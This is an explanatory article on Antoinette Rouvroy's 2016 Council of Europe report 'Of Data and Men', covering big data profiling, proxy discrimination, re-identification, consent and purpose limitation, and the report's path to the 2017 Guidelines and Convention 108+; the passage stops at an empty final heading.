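# Antoinette Rouvroy's Council of Europe report "Of Data and Men": big data, profiling and fundamental rights

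## What the report is and how it came to be written

*Of Data and Men* is a 37-page report on big data and fundamental rights by Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal philosopher at the University of Namur in Belgium. She wrote it for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg whose member states have all signed the European Convention on Human Rights. The final version is dated 11 January 2016. Rouvroy's central claim is that big data gives power over people mainly through profiles, and perhaps much less through knowing who they are. Data protection law covers data about identified or identifiable people, so she goes through the Council's data protection treaty article by article, asks where it still works, and proposes changes. According to a notice on the cover, the views are the author's and do not necessarily reflect the Council's official position.

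The treaty is Convention 108 of 1981, on the automatic processing of personal data, and countries outside Europe may also join it. Its parties send representatives to a Consultative Committee, known as the T-PD, which at the time met in plenary once a year. The report went to the committee's Bureau, a small elected group that prepares its work. The parties were then negotiating a modernised treaty, now called Convention 108+, and Rouvroy worked from a draft of it.

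Rouvroy held a permanent research post from the FNRS, Belgium's national fund for scientific research, at CRIDS, Namur's research centre on information, law and society. Rouvroy had written about profiling since at least 2008 and brought a worked-out theory to the treaty.

### The basic concepts

Convention 108 protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. That individual is called the data subject, and the body that decides why and how to process the data is called the controller. Two of the controller's duties recur in the debate on big data. Purpose limitation forbids the controller to use data in ways incompatible with the purpose stated at collection. Data minimisation allows it to process only the data necessary for that purpose. For example, a shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a sofa may not use the address for an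 unrelated purpose, and it may not ask for the customer's religion.

Big data tends to conflict with both rules. Rouvroy describes it by volume, variety and velocity, the three features found in most definitions. Storage has become so cheap that organisations keep data by default, including data that have served their purpose or might be useful one day. A record's value comes from the other records an analyst can correlate it with, so even trivial, anonymous records become worth having in bulk. These records come from public registers, court decisions, social media posts, bank transactions, phones and connected watches, and they arrive faster than people can follow. Past a certain threshold, only automated analysis can turn the data into usable information, so Rouvroy applies the term to the software as well as the data. The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals*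 (2017), which the T-PD adopted a year after the report, also define big data to include both.

Rouvroy's figures for the growth of data are inconsistent. The report puts the digital universe at 1,200 billion billion bytes (1.2 zettabytes) and expects it to grow tenfold by 2020, to 44 zettabytes. Tenfold growth would give 12 zettabytes, though the report's argument doesn't depend on the figure.

Software uses such data from many people to build profiles, which are statistical models of behaviour. These are then applied to individuals, for instance to set an insurance premium or to pick out travellers for a search. Categorisation places people in groups that exist before the analysis begins, such as age brackets or nationalities. In clustering, an algorithm forms the groups from the data, and the people in them usually do not know that they belong together. This creates problems for discrimination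 law, including the rules on indirect discrimination, which cover a rule or model that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without justification.

Removing names from the data does not fully protect people either. Someone can often link an anonymous record back to a person by combining the dataset with other data (re-identification). A profile can also affect people whom nobody has identified.

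Rouvroy calls the style of government that grows out of this "algorithmic governmentality". The word "governmentality" comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for ways of exercising power. Under algorithmic governmentality, public bodies and companies that once acted through rules and categories people could debate publicly now act on predictions drawn from data.

### Privacy and data protection

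Rouvroy distinguishes data protection from privacy, two rights that everyday speech treats as one. Drawing on the legal scholar Orla Lynskey, she argues that data protection adds to privacy by aiming to reduce the imbalances of information and power between individuals and those who collect, store and process data about them. It also covers people who are merely identifiable, whether or not anyone takes steps to identify them, whereas Rouvroy reads the Strasbourg case *Friedl v Austria* to mean that a court can find a violation of privacy only if someone has at least identified the person.

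Philip Agre, a scholar of technology and privacy, describes control over personal information as control over part of the identity one shows to the world, while he defines privacy as freedom from unreasonable constraints on building that identity.

Rouvroy holds that Europe has chosen to view personal data in terms of the power they give to whoever controls them, rather than as goods that individuals should be able to sell. She associates the latter view with the "law and economics" approach and with advocates of a market in personal data.

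Much of the later argument depends on the idea that data protection exists to even out power. If it does, it should cover profiling even when nobody looks up a name. But the treaty's definition of personal data still requires an identifiable individual, and Rouvroy insists that a profile is not about any one person. Several of the report's proposals try to close this gap between the law's aim and its definition.

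### From outline to final version

At its meeting of 16 to 18 December 2014, the committee's Bureau heard Rouvroy on the main issues raised by big data and exchanged views, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2014). The agenda already included plans for a report by a "group of experts". According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2015), Rouvroy presented an outline in Paris in March 2015, and the Bureau agreed that a draft should go to the plenary in July.

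The drafts had two authors. In July, the agenda of the Council of Europe's *32nd Plenary meeting* (2015) listed a draft preliminary report by Rouvroy and Jean-Noël Colin, a professor of computer science at Namur. The agenda of the Council of Europe's *36th Bureau meeting* (2015) lists both names beside the October draft, which by then had its title. The January 2016 version names only Rouvroy as author, and she thanks Colin in a footnote for an attentive rereading and valuable comments. The French version, *Des données et des hommes* (2016), has the same date and the same thanks. Rouvroy does not explain the change in either version. It has some bearing on how to read the technical passages, since a computer scientist reviewed them but Rouvroy, a philosopher, is the only author of the final text.

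In the same footnote, Rouvroy thanks Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Politecnico di Torino, for comments on the part of the report about the treaty. Mantelero soon took over work on the subject.

### From the report to the Guidelines

In October 2015 the Bureau had to propose what to do next about big data, and by December it had decided on guidelines. The agenda of the Council of Europe's *37th Bureau meeting* (2015) lists a first draft, which the Secretariat, the committee's permanent staff, had prepared "on the basis of the expert report". Three months later the agenda of the Council of Europe's *38th Bureau meeting* (2016) names Mantelero as the expert on big data, but still lists Rouvroy's report as a document attached to the item.

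It is unclear who wrote the first draft of the Guidelines. A footnote in the Guidelines credits Mantelero with "the initial draft and subsequent versions", which is hard to reconcile with the December agenda. Mantelero may already have been drafting for the Secretariat, or the credit may apply only from the revision of early 2016. The committee kept the same document number for the draft throughout. The final text does not mention Rouvroy. The records establish that the drafters started from the report, or at least had it available, but determining how much of it they kept would require comparing the two texts.

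Adoption took longer than planned. The committee had put the draft on the agenda of the Council of Europe's *33rd Plenary meeting* (2016) for adoption that summer, with a compilation of written comments and an addendum. After discussing it with Mantelero, the members sent it back to the Bureau for revision, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2016) of that meeting. In October the Bureau heard by video from Joseph Alhadeff, who chaired the digital economy commission of the International Chamber of Commerce, and agreed to revise the text in light of the discussion and further written comments. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2016) of the October meeting does not record what Alhadeff argued.

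A last call for comments went out in November, with a deadline of the 25th. On 11 November, Franklin (2016), in *T-PD-BUR40*, passed it on to the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition, an observer at the Council's media committee. The message included a note telling the committee's members that they had too little time to form a common position, so the staff would forward individual comments. By then the draft was in its fourth revision.

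The Guidelines are dated 23 January 2017. The T-PD adopted them by written procedure, consulting 50 voting members. Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg abstained, and Germany and Ireland objected. The footnote listing these votes gives no reasons for them. Luxembourg's abstention is odd, since its delegate, Gérard Lommel, was second vice-chair of the Bureau during the autumn revisions. Many people had worked on the text by then, so it would be guesswork to read the two objections as a verdict on Rouvroy's ideas.

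The Guidelines are also not binding. They recommend ways of applying the Convention's principles to big data, whereas Rouvroy's terms of reference included the possible revision of the Convention itself. Some of the report's proposals are new wording for particular articles, which could be adopted only through the treaty negotiation.

### The treaty negotiation

That negotiation was well advanced when Rouvroy began. The T-PD completed its first reading of the proposals at the end of 2011, according to a Council of Europe account of the early work. Government delegations then worked on the text in an ad hoc committee, CAHDATA. CAHDATA approved the text at what the Bureau recorded as the committee's "third and last meeting", on 1 to 3 December 2014. Rouvroy spoke to the Bureau about big data two weeks later.

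The European Commission had entered reservations on behalf of the European Union, and the Bureau was still discussing reservations to the draft in March 2016. CAHDATA met again after all, on 15 and 16 June 2016, and finished its work. The file then went to the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, where a group of rapporteurs took it up that autumn.

Rouvroy's amendments reached the Bureau in final form thirteen months after CAHDATA had approved the text and five months before CAHDATA closed the file. Their lateness cannot have helped, but it may not be why they failed, since the draft was still open on disputed points in those five months and governments may have had substantive objections. The Bureau listed the report under "Big data" and the treaty under a separate item, so there is no sign in the agendas that anyone formally tabled the amendments. Cécile de Terwangne,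 the committee's regular expert on the treaty, was research director at Rouvroy's own centre, so distance between the two projects was not the obstacle.

The final treaty has new article numbers. Anyone who reads the report beside Convention 108+ needs the following key.

| Subject | Draft used by Rouvroy | Convention 108+ |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for processing, including consent; purpose and minimisation | Article 5 | Article 5 |
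| Transparency of processing | Article 7bis | Article 8 |
| Rights of the data subject, including those on automated decisions | Article 8 | Article 9 |
| Additional obligations of controllers, including impact assessment | Article 8bis | Article 10 |
| Supervisory authorities | Article 12bis | Article 15 |

Articles 6, on sensitive data, and 7, on data security, keep their numbers.

The amending protocol opened for signature on 10 October 2018. At first it could enter into force only once every party to Convention 108 had ratified it, but since 11 October 2023 ratification by 38 parties has been enough. In mid-2025 fewer than 38 had ratified it, so the 1981 Convention was still the treaty in force.

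### How the report is built

Rouvroy divides the report into two parts. The first describes the data, the ways of processing them and the ethical, legal and political questions together, because she thinks nobody can judge big data by the standards of the rule of law without understanding how the algorithms work. It concentrates on the modelling of human behaviour, mostly by data mining and machine learning, and leaves aside uses such as climate analysis, because people, unlike things, react to how others describe them. They may conform to a label or defy it, sometimes in advance.

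The second part roughly follows the order of the articles in the draft Convention. It starts with the definition of personal data, then covers consent, purpose, sensitive data, security and transparency, and ends with the rights of people who face automated decisions. Rouvroy puts the concrete proposals in boxes, separate from the argument, to help the reader. She remarks that the subject really called for writing in at least three dimensions.

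## How profiling works and why it strains discrimination law

Before turning to the treaty, Rouvroy describes what happens between collecting data and making a decision about a person. Data protection law mostly covers the handling of one person's record from collection to use, whereas profiling starts with many people's records, and the person it affects may appear only at the end.

### From stored data to a decision

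Profiling begins with data that organisations keep by default. Some of these data come from brokers, firms that buy, combine and resell records. People never deal with these firms directly, so they cannot know what the brokers hold about them. Raw data have little value until someone extracts, cleans and standardises them, and that work has not become cheaper the way storage has.

Software then searches the data for correlations, or characteristics that tend to occur together. Older statistical work starts with a hypothesis and collects data to test it. Here the data come first, and nobody needs to know why two things go together. Rouvroy's example is call centres that recruit with "workforce optimisation" software. The software looks for traits that statistically predict good performance, such as belonging to two social networks rather than one or three, instead of judging a CV and an interview.

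A profile is a set of such correlations, and an algorithm can learn it in two ways. In supervised learning, a person supplies examples with the right answers, such as medical measurements with their diagnoses, and the algorithm searches for a rule that also works on new cases. In unsupervised learning, such as clustering, the examples come without answers, and the algorithm searches for structure in them.

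The next step is to apply the profile to someone. The explanatory memorandum in the Council of Europe's *The protection of individuals with regard to automatic processing of personal data* (2010) illustrates this with credit scoring. A bank analyses the histories of thousands or millions of good and bad payers to find which characteristics go with repayment. It then asks a new applicant some apparently harmless questions and calculates a score. Even an applicant who has never borrowed money gets a credit rating, based on the behaviour of strangers. In the memorandum's terms, profiling creates new personal data from data about a group. The memorandum does not count it as profiling when a bank picks out customers who earn over €10,000 a month and own at least €1 million, because the bank is only looking up facts.

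Finally, the software adds the outcome to the data. If the customer doesn't behave as predicted, the software uses the error to adjust the model.

### Who chooses the categories

Official statistics also sort people into groups, but Rouvroy thinks they do so in a healthier way. She relies on Alain Desrosières, a French statistician and historian of statistics, who held that statistics rest on social conventions. Before anyone can count the unemployed, people have to agree on who is unemployed. Desrosières called such agreements "conventions of equivalence". Because people make these conventions, others can dispute them. They can also object that a statistic describes large numbers of cases and proves nothing about a particular one.

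According to Rouvroy, profiling weakens both objections. Its categories seem to come directly from the data, so there is no visible convention to challenge. It also keeps the unusual cases that older methods discarded as too far from the average, so it seems able to fit everyone.

This is a fair description of clustering, but it fits supervised learning less well. In *Profiling and Convention 108+*, a report for the T-PD, Frenay and Poullet (2019) explain supervised learning with an estate agency that wants to predict house prices. The agency chooses what to predict and which features to use, such as surface area and number of bedrooms, and the software calculates how much weight to give each one. A bank likewise has to define a "bad payer" before it can train a model, for example as someone who missed one instalment or someone who never paid at all. That definition is also a convention,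 but a company settled it privately. Rouvroy concedes that an algorithm without hypotheses still contains assumptions. Her political complaint doesn't depend on categories arising by themselves, only on the public having no say in them.

### Whether a profile can be wrong

For Rouvroy, such models are meant to be useful quickly and at low cost, whether or not they describe the world correctly. She calls this "reliability without truth", a phrase from the philosopher of science Eric Winsberg, who was writing about computer simulations in physics. People who simulate fluids sometimes add an "artificial viscosity" that no real fluid has, because it improves the results. Such simulations start from theory and often stand in for missing data, which is nearly the reverse of data mining. They are also trusted partly because they use techniques with a record of success, so Winsberg's phrase gives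 little support to the idea that checking no longer matters.

Rouvroy writes that when events contradict a profile, this is "in no way a failure", because the model uses the deviation to refine itself. This is wrong as a general claim, because a model can correct only errors that a person or program has measured. Developers routinely train a model on part of their records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes in the rest. According to the Council of Europe memorandum, one can generally calculate two error rates, one for people whom a profile wrongly puts in a category and one for people whom it wrongly leaves out.

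Google Flu Trends, which estimated the level of influenza from what people typed into Google, is a good counterexample. Rouvroy mentions it only as a use of big data that needs no personal data if the anonymisation is careful. Google had a constant supply of new searches, but in 2014 David Lazer and colleagues compared the service's estimates for the United States with official figures on visits to doctors and found them too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Wagner (2017), in *Study on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms*, a draft for another Council of Europe committee, cites the case as a warning about claims of accuracy.

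However, the forecasts could be checked against an independent count, and they did not stop people from going to the doctor. Rouvroy's argument is stronger for predictions that people act on. A bank can see which of its loans went bad, but it never learns whether an applicant it turned down for a low score would have repaid. Similarly, an airline that keeps a passenger off a plane because of a terrorism profile never learns whether the profile was right. The memorandum's two error rates are therefore easy to calculate from records that predate the model, but much harder to calculate once the model controls the decisions. A bank could recover the missing evidence by lending to a random sample of low scorers, at some cost, but nobody is likely to run a similar test with suspected terrorists.

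Rouvroy locates the problem in a new rationality in the algorithms themselves, whereas Wagner thinks the belief that algorithms make neutral predictions has more to do with how people perceive and use them. Wagner therefore wants scrutiny of the whole decision-making process around the software. The lost evidence fits this view rather well, since it is lost through the bank's use of the score.

### Pooled risk and individual prices

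Insurance is the main case in which Rouvroy expects accurate profiles to do harm. She follows François Ewald, a French historian of the welfare state, who argued that, strictly speaking, individual risk does not exist. An accident happens to one person, but its probability can only be calculated over a population. The insurer's job is to assemble that population, whose members then share the cost of bad luck.

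An invented example shows how prices change when an insurer knows more about its customers. Suppose 1,000 people insure themselves against a loss of €10,000. In a given year, 900 of them have a 1% chance of the loss and the other 100 have an 11% chance. The insurer can expect 20 claims, totalling €200,000. If it cannot tell the two groups apart, it has to charge everyone €200, leaving aside its own costs. If a profile separates them, the fair price becomes €100 for most people and €1,100 for the rest. With perfect foresight, the 20 people about to suffer a loss would each be charged the full €10,000, so insurance would have no point.

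Rouvroy calls the result a "post-actuarial" society, in which premiums adjust in real time to each person's driving, diet and exercise. She accepts that this could encourage better behaviour, but objects that it undoes solidarity, much as giving insurers genetic test results would. The Council of Europe memorandum had made a similar point about health insurers in 2010. But insurers have always divided people into classes, as Ewald himself says, and in the example each group still shares the remaining risk. Profiling lets insurers divide people more finely. How much risk pooling a society should require is a political question, and the answer probably differs between car insurance and health insurance.

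### Health from a shopping basket

The law gives extra protection to a list of sensitive types of data, including health, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin. Rouvroy doubts that a list is still enough, because film choices give clues to a person's politics, and food purchases give clues to religion and health. She reports a claim by the consultancy Deloitte that a supermarket's shopping database can reveal a person's present and future health, including a tendency to diabetes, heart disease or depression, about as accurately as a medical examination. She takes the claim from a civil rights report by the American group Upturn and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how accurate such predictions are.

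Her argument holds even if profiling is much less accurate than that. Insurance applicants have traditionally declared the illnesses they know about. An insurer with a moderately good profile might detect a tendency the customer doesn't know about, and the customer, rather than the insurer, would then lack information.

Under the draft treaty, data could already be sensitive either inherently or because of how someone used them. Article 6 of Convention 108+ keeps part of this idea, since it covers personal data processed for what they reveal about matters such as health or beliefs. A list of sensitive facts may therefore still be useful if the law also forbids people to infer them, but it fails if it covers only records labelled "health" from the start.

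### New groups and old discrimination

Rouvroy raises two problems for discrimination law and tends to run them together. They need different remedies.

One strain on discrimination law comes from clustering. European Union directives forbid discrimination on listed grounds such as sex, age, religion and ethnic origin. People usually know that they belong to these groups, and they can organise to defend themselves. But applicants whom a call centre rejects for belonging to three social networks have probably never met one another and cannot point to a protected ground. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights is more open, because its list ends with "other status", but a person still has to discover the group before complaining of discrimination.

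Profiling can also hide older discrimination. Rouvroy imagines employment records from a region where women were promoted less often or left early. If software learns from these records who makes a successful employee, its output will present women's worse performance as a fact and hide the discrimination that produced it.

Deleting the column for sex does not solve this. In an invented example, a firm had 500 women and 500 men who were equally good at their jobs. Managers promoted 40% of the men and 20% of the women. Four hundred of the women and 100 of the men had taken a career break, which made no difference to the managers.

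| Past employees | Women promoted | Men promoted | Everyone promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 80 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 500 (24%) |
| No career break | 20 of 100 | 160 of 400 | 180 of 500 (36%) |

A model trained only on career breaks and promotions learns the last column, giving a score of 24 to anyone with a break and 36 to anyone without one. If new applicants resemble the old staff, women will average 26.4 and men 33.6, although the model has no data on anyone's sex. The career break is a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that carries information about a protected one. If the firm interviews only the applicants with the higher score, it will see 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Women will then be a quarter as likely as men to get an interview, whereas they were half as likely to be promoted under the old managers.

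Testing on held-out records would not expose the problem. Those records come from the same managers, so they would show the same rates of 24% and 36%, and the model would pass. To find the discrimination, someone has to compare the results for women and men, which requires knowing each person's sex. Indirect discrimination law covers this case, and the remaining dispute would be over justification. But the rejected call-centre applicants would need a new legal ground or some other protection.

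Rouvroy cites a real case, *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015) by Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta. She refers to male and female "respondents", but they were 1,000 automated browsers. The researchers set half to "male" and half to "female" in Google's advertising settings, sent them all to websites about jobs, and recorded the advertisements that appeared. Google showed advertisements for a coaching service for executive jobs paying over $200,000 to the male browsers 1,852 times and to the female browsers 318 times.

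The browsers differed only in the declared sex, which the researchers assigned at random, so that setting must have caused the gap. The study therefore shows that outsiders can detect unequal treatment without seeing the algorithm. But the researchers could not tell whether the advertiser had asked for men or Google's software had learned to show the ad to men more often. The study also does not illustrate proxies or hidden clusters, because the system received the person's sex directly.

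Some writers expect profiling to reduce discrimination. Rouvroy discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who suggests that majorities dislike data mining because they would rather have the police watch small groups without political power than share the scrutiny themselves. On this view, software that ignores race might treat airport passengers more equally than officers do. Rouvroy replies that the data already reflect the norms of the society that produced them. The example of the invented firm supports her point, though it does not show that software is always worse than the managers it replaces. Wagner adds that bias in a program may become standard practice, and that people may question it less than they would a human decision.

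### The Council's profiling standards

*Application of Convention 108 to the profiling mechanism* (Dinant, Lazaro and colleagues, 2008), which Rouvroy co-wrote for the same committee eight years before her own report, had already addressed these questions. It divided profiling into collecting data, searching for correlations and applying them to a person. Rouvroy and her four co-authors noted that the first two stages can run on anonymous data, which falls outside the Convention, but they wanted the requirements of lawfulness, transparency and proportionality to apply from the start. They favoured banning searches for correlations between consumer profiles and traits such as race, and thought that inferring such traits from purchases should in principle be unlawful.

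They also asked for a recommendation, which the Committee of Ministers adopted in November 2010. The Council of Europe memorandum treats the three stages as one continuous process, so the recommendation indirectly covers anonymous group data. It even limits the search for unexpected correlations. For example, a company that sells an ordinary consumer product should not ask whether people own a goldfish. The text is milder on sensitive data than the study. Its preamble recognises that profiling can generate new sensitive data, but the rule itself does not mention prediction, and it allows sensitive data to be used where this is necessary for a lawful and specific purpose and national law provides safeguards.

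In its *ENDitorial*, the digital rights network EDRi objected to a June 2010 draft because it let states use profiling without following the parts on lawfulness, information and individual rights. The final version still allows this for purposes such as state security and crime prevention, if the exception is necessary and has a basis in law.

By 2019 the methods had changed enough for the T-PD to commission the report by Frenay and Yves Poullet, a co-author of the 2008 study. Its technical chapters distinguish training a model from using it for prediction, and show that different organisations often handle the two. One company may supply the data, another train the model, and a third apply it to customers. The firm that infers something about a person may therefore know little about the group from which the inference was drawn.

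The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)8 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2021) replaced the 2010 text and goes further on both subjects. It recommends prohibiting processing to detect or predict health, ethnic origin, beliefs and similar matters unless the data are strictly necessary and the law provides safeguards. People may ask to see the data a profiling system has inferred about them. If there are signs of direct or indirect discrimination, it strongly recommends that controllers provide evidence that there is none. It also calls for specific accuracy thresholds and an assessment of the results for discrimination. The example of the invented firm shows why a model needs both checks.

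The recommendation says that profiling must not discriminate against "individuals, groups or communities". Its preamble still describes people as placed in "predetermined categories". This phrase, kept from the 2010 recommendation, does not reflect Rouvroy's point about clustering. But the definition of high-risk profiling includes significant effects on the group that the profiling identifies, wording that can cover a cluster. The recommendation also says that supervisory authorities should look into collective risks and accept complaints from associations, on behalf of a group or in the general interest. Complaints in the general interest matter most for people in clusters, who are unlikely to have an association of their own. Like its predecessor, the recommendation does not bind the member states.

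## Anonymity, consent and purpose limitation

Rouvroy rejects the argument that Convention 108 no longer applies once an organisation removes names from its data. She argues that people can still be re-identified, and that a profile can affect them even if nobody re-identifies them.

### Re-identification

Rouvroy's main evidence on the first point is *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli, Singh and colleagues, 2015), a study of three months of credit card purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The records contained no names or account numbers, only a code for each customer and the shop, day and price of each purchase. The researchers picked a few purchases at random from one customer's record and checked whether anyone else in the dataset had made the same ones. If nobody had, they counted the customer as re-identified. For example, suppose someone knows that Scott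 went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant the next day. If only one customer did both, that record must be Scott's, and it lists everything else he bought.

Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing the approximate prices as well raised the share by 22% on average. Rouvroy reports that knowing the amount of a single transaction adds a further 20%, which can't be right because the total would exceed 100%. Making the data less precise gave only a little protection. When the researchers replaced each shop with a cluster of 350 shops and each day with a 15-day period, four purchases with approximate prices singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten purchases singled out more than 80%.

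Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *Supplementary Materials for How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, object that a person can be unique in a dataset without being identified. The 1.1 million customers were probably only part of the country's population, so somebody outside the dataset may have made the same four purchases. Even if a record is unique in the whole population, someone must link it to a source that contains names to identify the customer, and outsiders rarely know when and where a stranger went shopping.

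They also think de Montjoye and colleagues chose a poor way to anonymise the data. They prefer k-anonymity, which alters the records until each one shares its identifying features with at least k − 1 others. An attacker who knows those features then has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right record. They tested this on 3,985,166 discharge records from Californian hospitals, after filling in plausible values where the state had masked the real ones. No record remained unique, and the data lost less detail than under the safest blurring they tried.

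But k-anonymity doesn't always protect confidential information. If everyone in a group of matching records has cancer, the attacker learns the patient's diagnosis without knowing which record is theirs. To address this, Sánchez and colleagues added a second method, t-closeness, which forms the groups so that each has roughly the same mix of confidential values as the whole dataset. In their test, it removed the risk of learning from a group that a patient's hospital charges were above $100,000.

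De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, reply that the hospital data do not resemble modern datasets with very many details per person, on which the methods fail. Both sides may be right about their own data. Sánchez and colleagues treated nine features of each patient as identifying, whereas a card record is a long series of purchases, any of which an attacker might know. Sánchez and colleagues mention a version of k-anonymity for such series but did not test it.

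Rouvroy's conclusion holds despite the objection. She argues that anonymity is relative and depends on how much data an organisation keeps, how varied the data are and how long it keeps them. But she treats the 90% figure as the share of people an attacker could actually identify, when it measures how distinctive the records are.

### Profiles without a name

Better anonymisation would not solve the second problem. Credit scoring already relies on strangers' records, and Rouvroy writes that for this purpose our neighbours' data are as good as our own. In the cancer example, the attacker also learns something about a person from a group. A strong form of t-closeness would prevent this by breaking the link between people's features and their diagnoses. But a company needs that link to build a profile, so it has no reason to break it.

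Rouvroy considers treating anonymous data as personal whenever their use could affect someone's social or economic opportunities, but she sees practical obstacles. Nobody can say when a record starts to contribute to a profile, or know in advance whose personal data it should count as. If people had rights over any neighbour's data that a company might use to profile them, many people could claim the same record, which she calls "completely unmanageable".

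Rouvroy prefers to make organisations assess the risk of re-identification before they anonymise data. They would tell the people concerned the result before asking for consent, and again if the risk increased. The assessment would need regular review, because a record that is safe today may become identifiable when someone publishes another dataset. Rouvroy admits that nobody can list all the data that might be combined with a record. She still expects the duty to make people more careful about consenting and organisations more careful about combining datasets.

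The organisation has to know who people are to warn them years later, a further difficulty that Rouvroy does not discuss. It could keep a list of everyone in the dataset, separate from the records, but for some datasets, such as one from an HIV clinic, the list alone would be sensitive.

The Council of Europe's 2017 Guidelines adopt most of this proposal. Under the Guidelines, controllers should assess the risk of re-identification, review it regularly and demonstrate that their measures are adequate. Rouvroy would base the assessment on the data themselves, whereas the Guidelines also take into account the time, effort and money re-identification would require. This partly answers the objection that few attackers know enough to re-identify people. The Guidelines do not expressly require controllers to tell people the result of the assessment.

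The Guidelines also deal with profiling, but only in a footnote, which counts information as personal data if someone uses it to single people out and make decisions about them based on group profiles. This protects the person to whom a company applies a profile, even if the company doesn't know their name. It also avoids the problem of the neighbours, because nobody gains rights over the records used to build the model, but it leaves the building of the model largely uncovered. A footnote in a non-binding text is also a weak basis for such a large extension of the law.

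### Consent and default settings

Article 5 of the draft requires processing to be based on the person's free, specific, informed and unambiguous consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law. Rouvroy thinks most people who consent to online tracking do so almost automatically because of how companies design the choice. She relies on Sunstein's *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (2012), which discusses rules that apply when people do nothing. The consent rate for organ donation was about 12% in Germany, where people had to sign up, and 99.9% in Austria, where the law presumed consent unless they objected.

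Sunstein gives three explanations for why people keep defaults. They put off decisions, especially difficult ones. They tend to assume that whoever set the default had good reasons. They also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and the default determines what counts as a loss. Rouvroy applies all three to data. Each click seems too trivial to bother about, users assume the default settings are sensible, and companies remind them that they will lose a faster, more personal service if they refuse.

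She adds a survey on whether people knowingly trade their data for benefits, as marketers often claim. Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015), in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, reported on telephone interviews with 1,506 American internet users. Only 4% agreed with all three statements describing such trades as fair, and 21% accepted the idea on a looser measure. The researchers classed 58% as resigned, because they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little.

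Rouvroy takes this to suggest that people consent more out of resignation than for the benefits, but the survey doesn't establish that. In the survey, 43% of people said they would let their supermarket record their purchases in return for discounts. Of those, 57% were resigned, almost exactly the share among everyone interviewed. Resignation didn't correlate with accepting the offer, but believing such trades are fair did predict it. The response rate was also only 10%, and attitudes may differ in Europe, where data protection law is stricter.

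A more useful result for judging consent came when the interviewers repeated the supermarket offer and described what the shop would infer from the purchases. Acceptance fell from 43% to 33% if the shop would infer whether people tended to buy low-fat food, and to 19% if it would infer their ethnic background. People with more general knowledge of marketing, however, were more likely to accept. So information can change people's decisions, provided it concerns the consequences of the particular choice.

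This makes it hard to agree with Rouvroy that the requirement of free and informed consent is "purely illusory". The report does not abandon consent either. It proposes that controllers guarantee that the decision is a personal choice, without offering benefits in exchange or manipulating how they present the choice, and suggests encouraging opt-in systems.

Rouvroy's proposal to tighten the consent requirement is compatible with her view that consent is an illusion if the aim is to make consent rare. Few people would give away their data for nothing, so companies would have to find another legal basis or do without the data. Rouvroy comes close to this position when she asks whether people should be able to give up a fundamental right at all. But her proposal would then effectively ban paying for data, including through loyalty cards, even for the minority who consider the trade fair.

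Sunstein's essay raises problems for her other two conditions. Someone has to decide what happens when a user does nothing, so no design is neutral. A ban on "tinkering" with choices would therefore need to specify which designs are acceptable. Opt-in rules can fail too. In 2010 the US Federal Reserve barred banks from charging certain overdraft fees unless customers had signed up for the overdraft service. Banks marketed it heavily, and large numbers of customers signed up. One bank suggested that accounts would keep working the same way for customers who signed up and would change for those who refused. A social network that depends on data has a similar motive to get users to opt in, and it can reach them even more easily.

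The 2017 Guidelines do not ban benefits or set a general opt-in rule. Under them, consent is not free if a clear imbalance of power affects the person's decision, and the controller has to show that no such imbalance exists or that it did not affect the decision. People must also be able to withdraw consent easily. Two other provisions fit the evidence rather well. Controllers should consider protective default settings, and they may offer an interface that simulates how the use of the data could affect the person. The supermarket answers suggest that such a simulation could change people's choices, though companies have little reason to build a persuasive one.

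### Data without a fixed purpose

Even a person who reads everything can consent only to uses that someone has described. Big data projects often start without a description of how the data will be used, which weakens both data minimisation and purpose limitation.

Data minimisation is hard to enforce because data are more useful in combination. A company can look for correlations between each new kind of data and every kind it already holds, so one more kind adds 10 pairs if it has 10 kinds and 1,000 pairs if it has 1,000. Most of these pairs will be useless, but nobody knows which in advance. The more data a company holds, the more reason it has to keep collecting, and if its purpose is to discover unexpected correlations, it can call almost any data necessary. Users also can't easily check whether a company collects only what it needs. Rouvroy gives the example of a phone company that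 tracks customers' locations when they are not using an app that needs them.

Rouvroy uses a Facebook experiment to discuss purpose limitation. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) studied 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts from friends and others fewer negative ones, and the researchers measured the emotional words in what the users then wrote. PNAS, the journal that published the study, issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that noted questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out.

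Rouvroy doubts that users who had agreed to let Facebook store their data for research and to improve the network meant to become "guinea pigs". In fact, Facebook added research to its data use policy only in May 2012, four months after the experiment. It could still argue that the experiment served to improve its service, but that purpose is so broad that it excludes very little. Purpose limitation also addresses only part of the case, because many people objected to Facebook manipulating what users saw, and choosing which posts to show is its ordinary service.

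Rouvroy wants the treaty to reaffirm purpose limitation "very firmly" and, where appropriate, extend it to anonymised data. She also suggests that organisations should need the data protection authority's approval before they set up anonymised databanks for big data. These proposals would cover the stage at which companies build profiles, which the Guidelines' footnote does not. But they would also weaken the incentive to anonymise, since a company would have the same duties whether or not it removed the names. Authorities would have to examine very many databanks, many of them for medical or transport research that harms nobody.

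### Regulating collection or use

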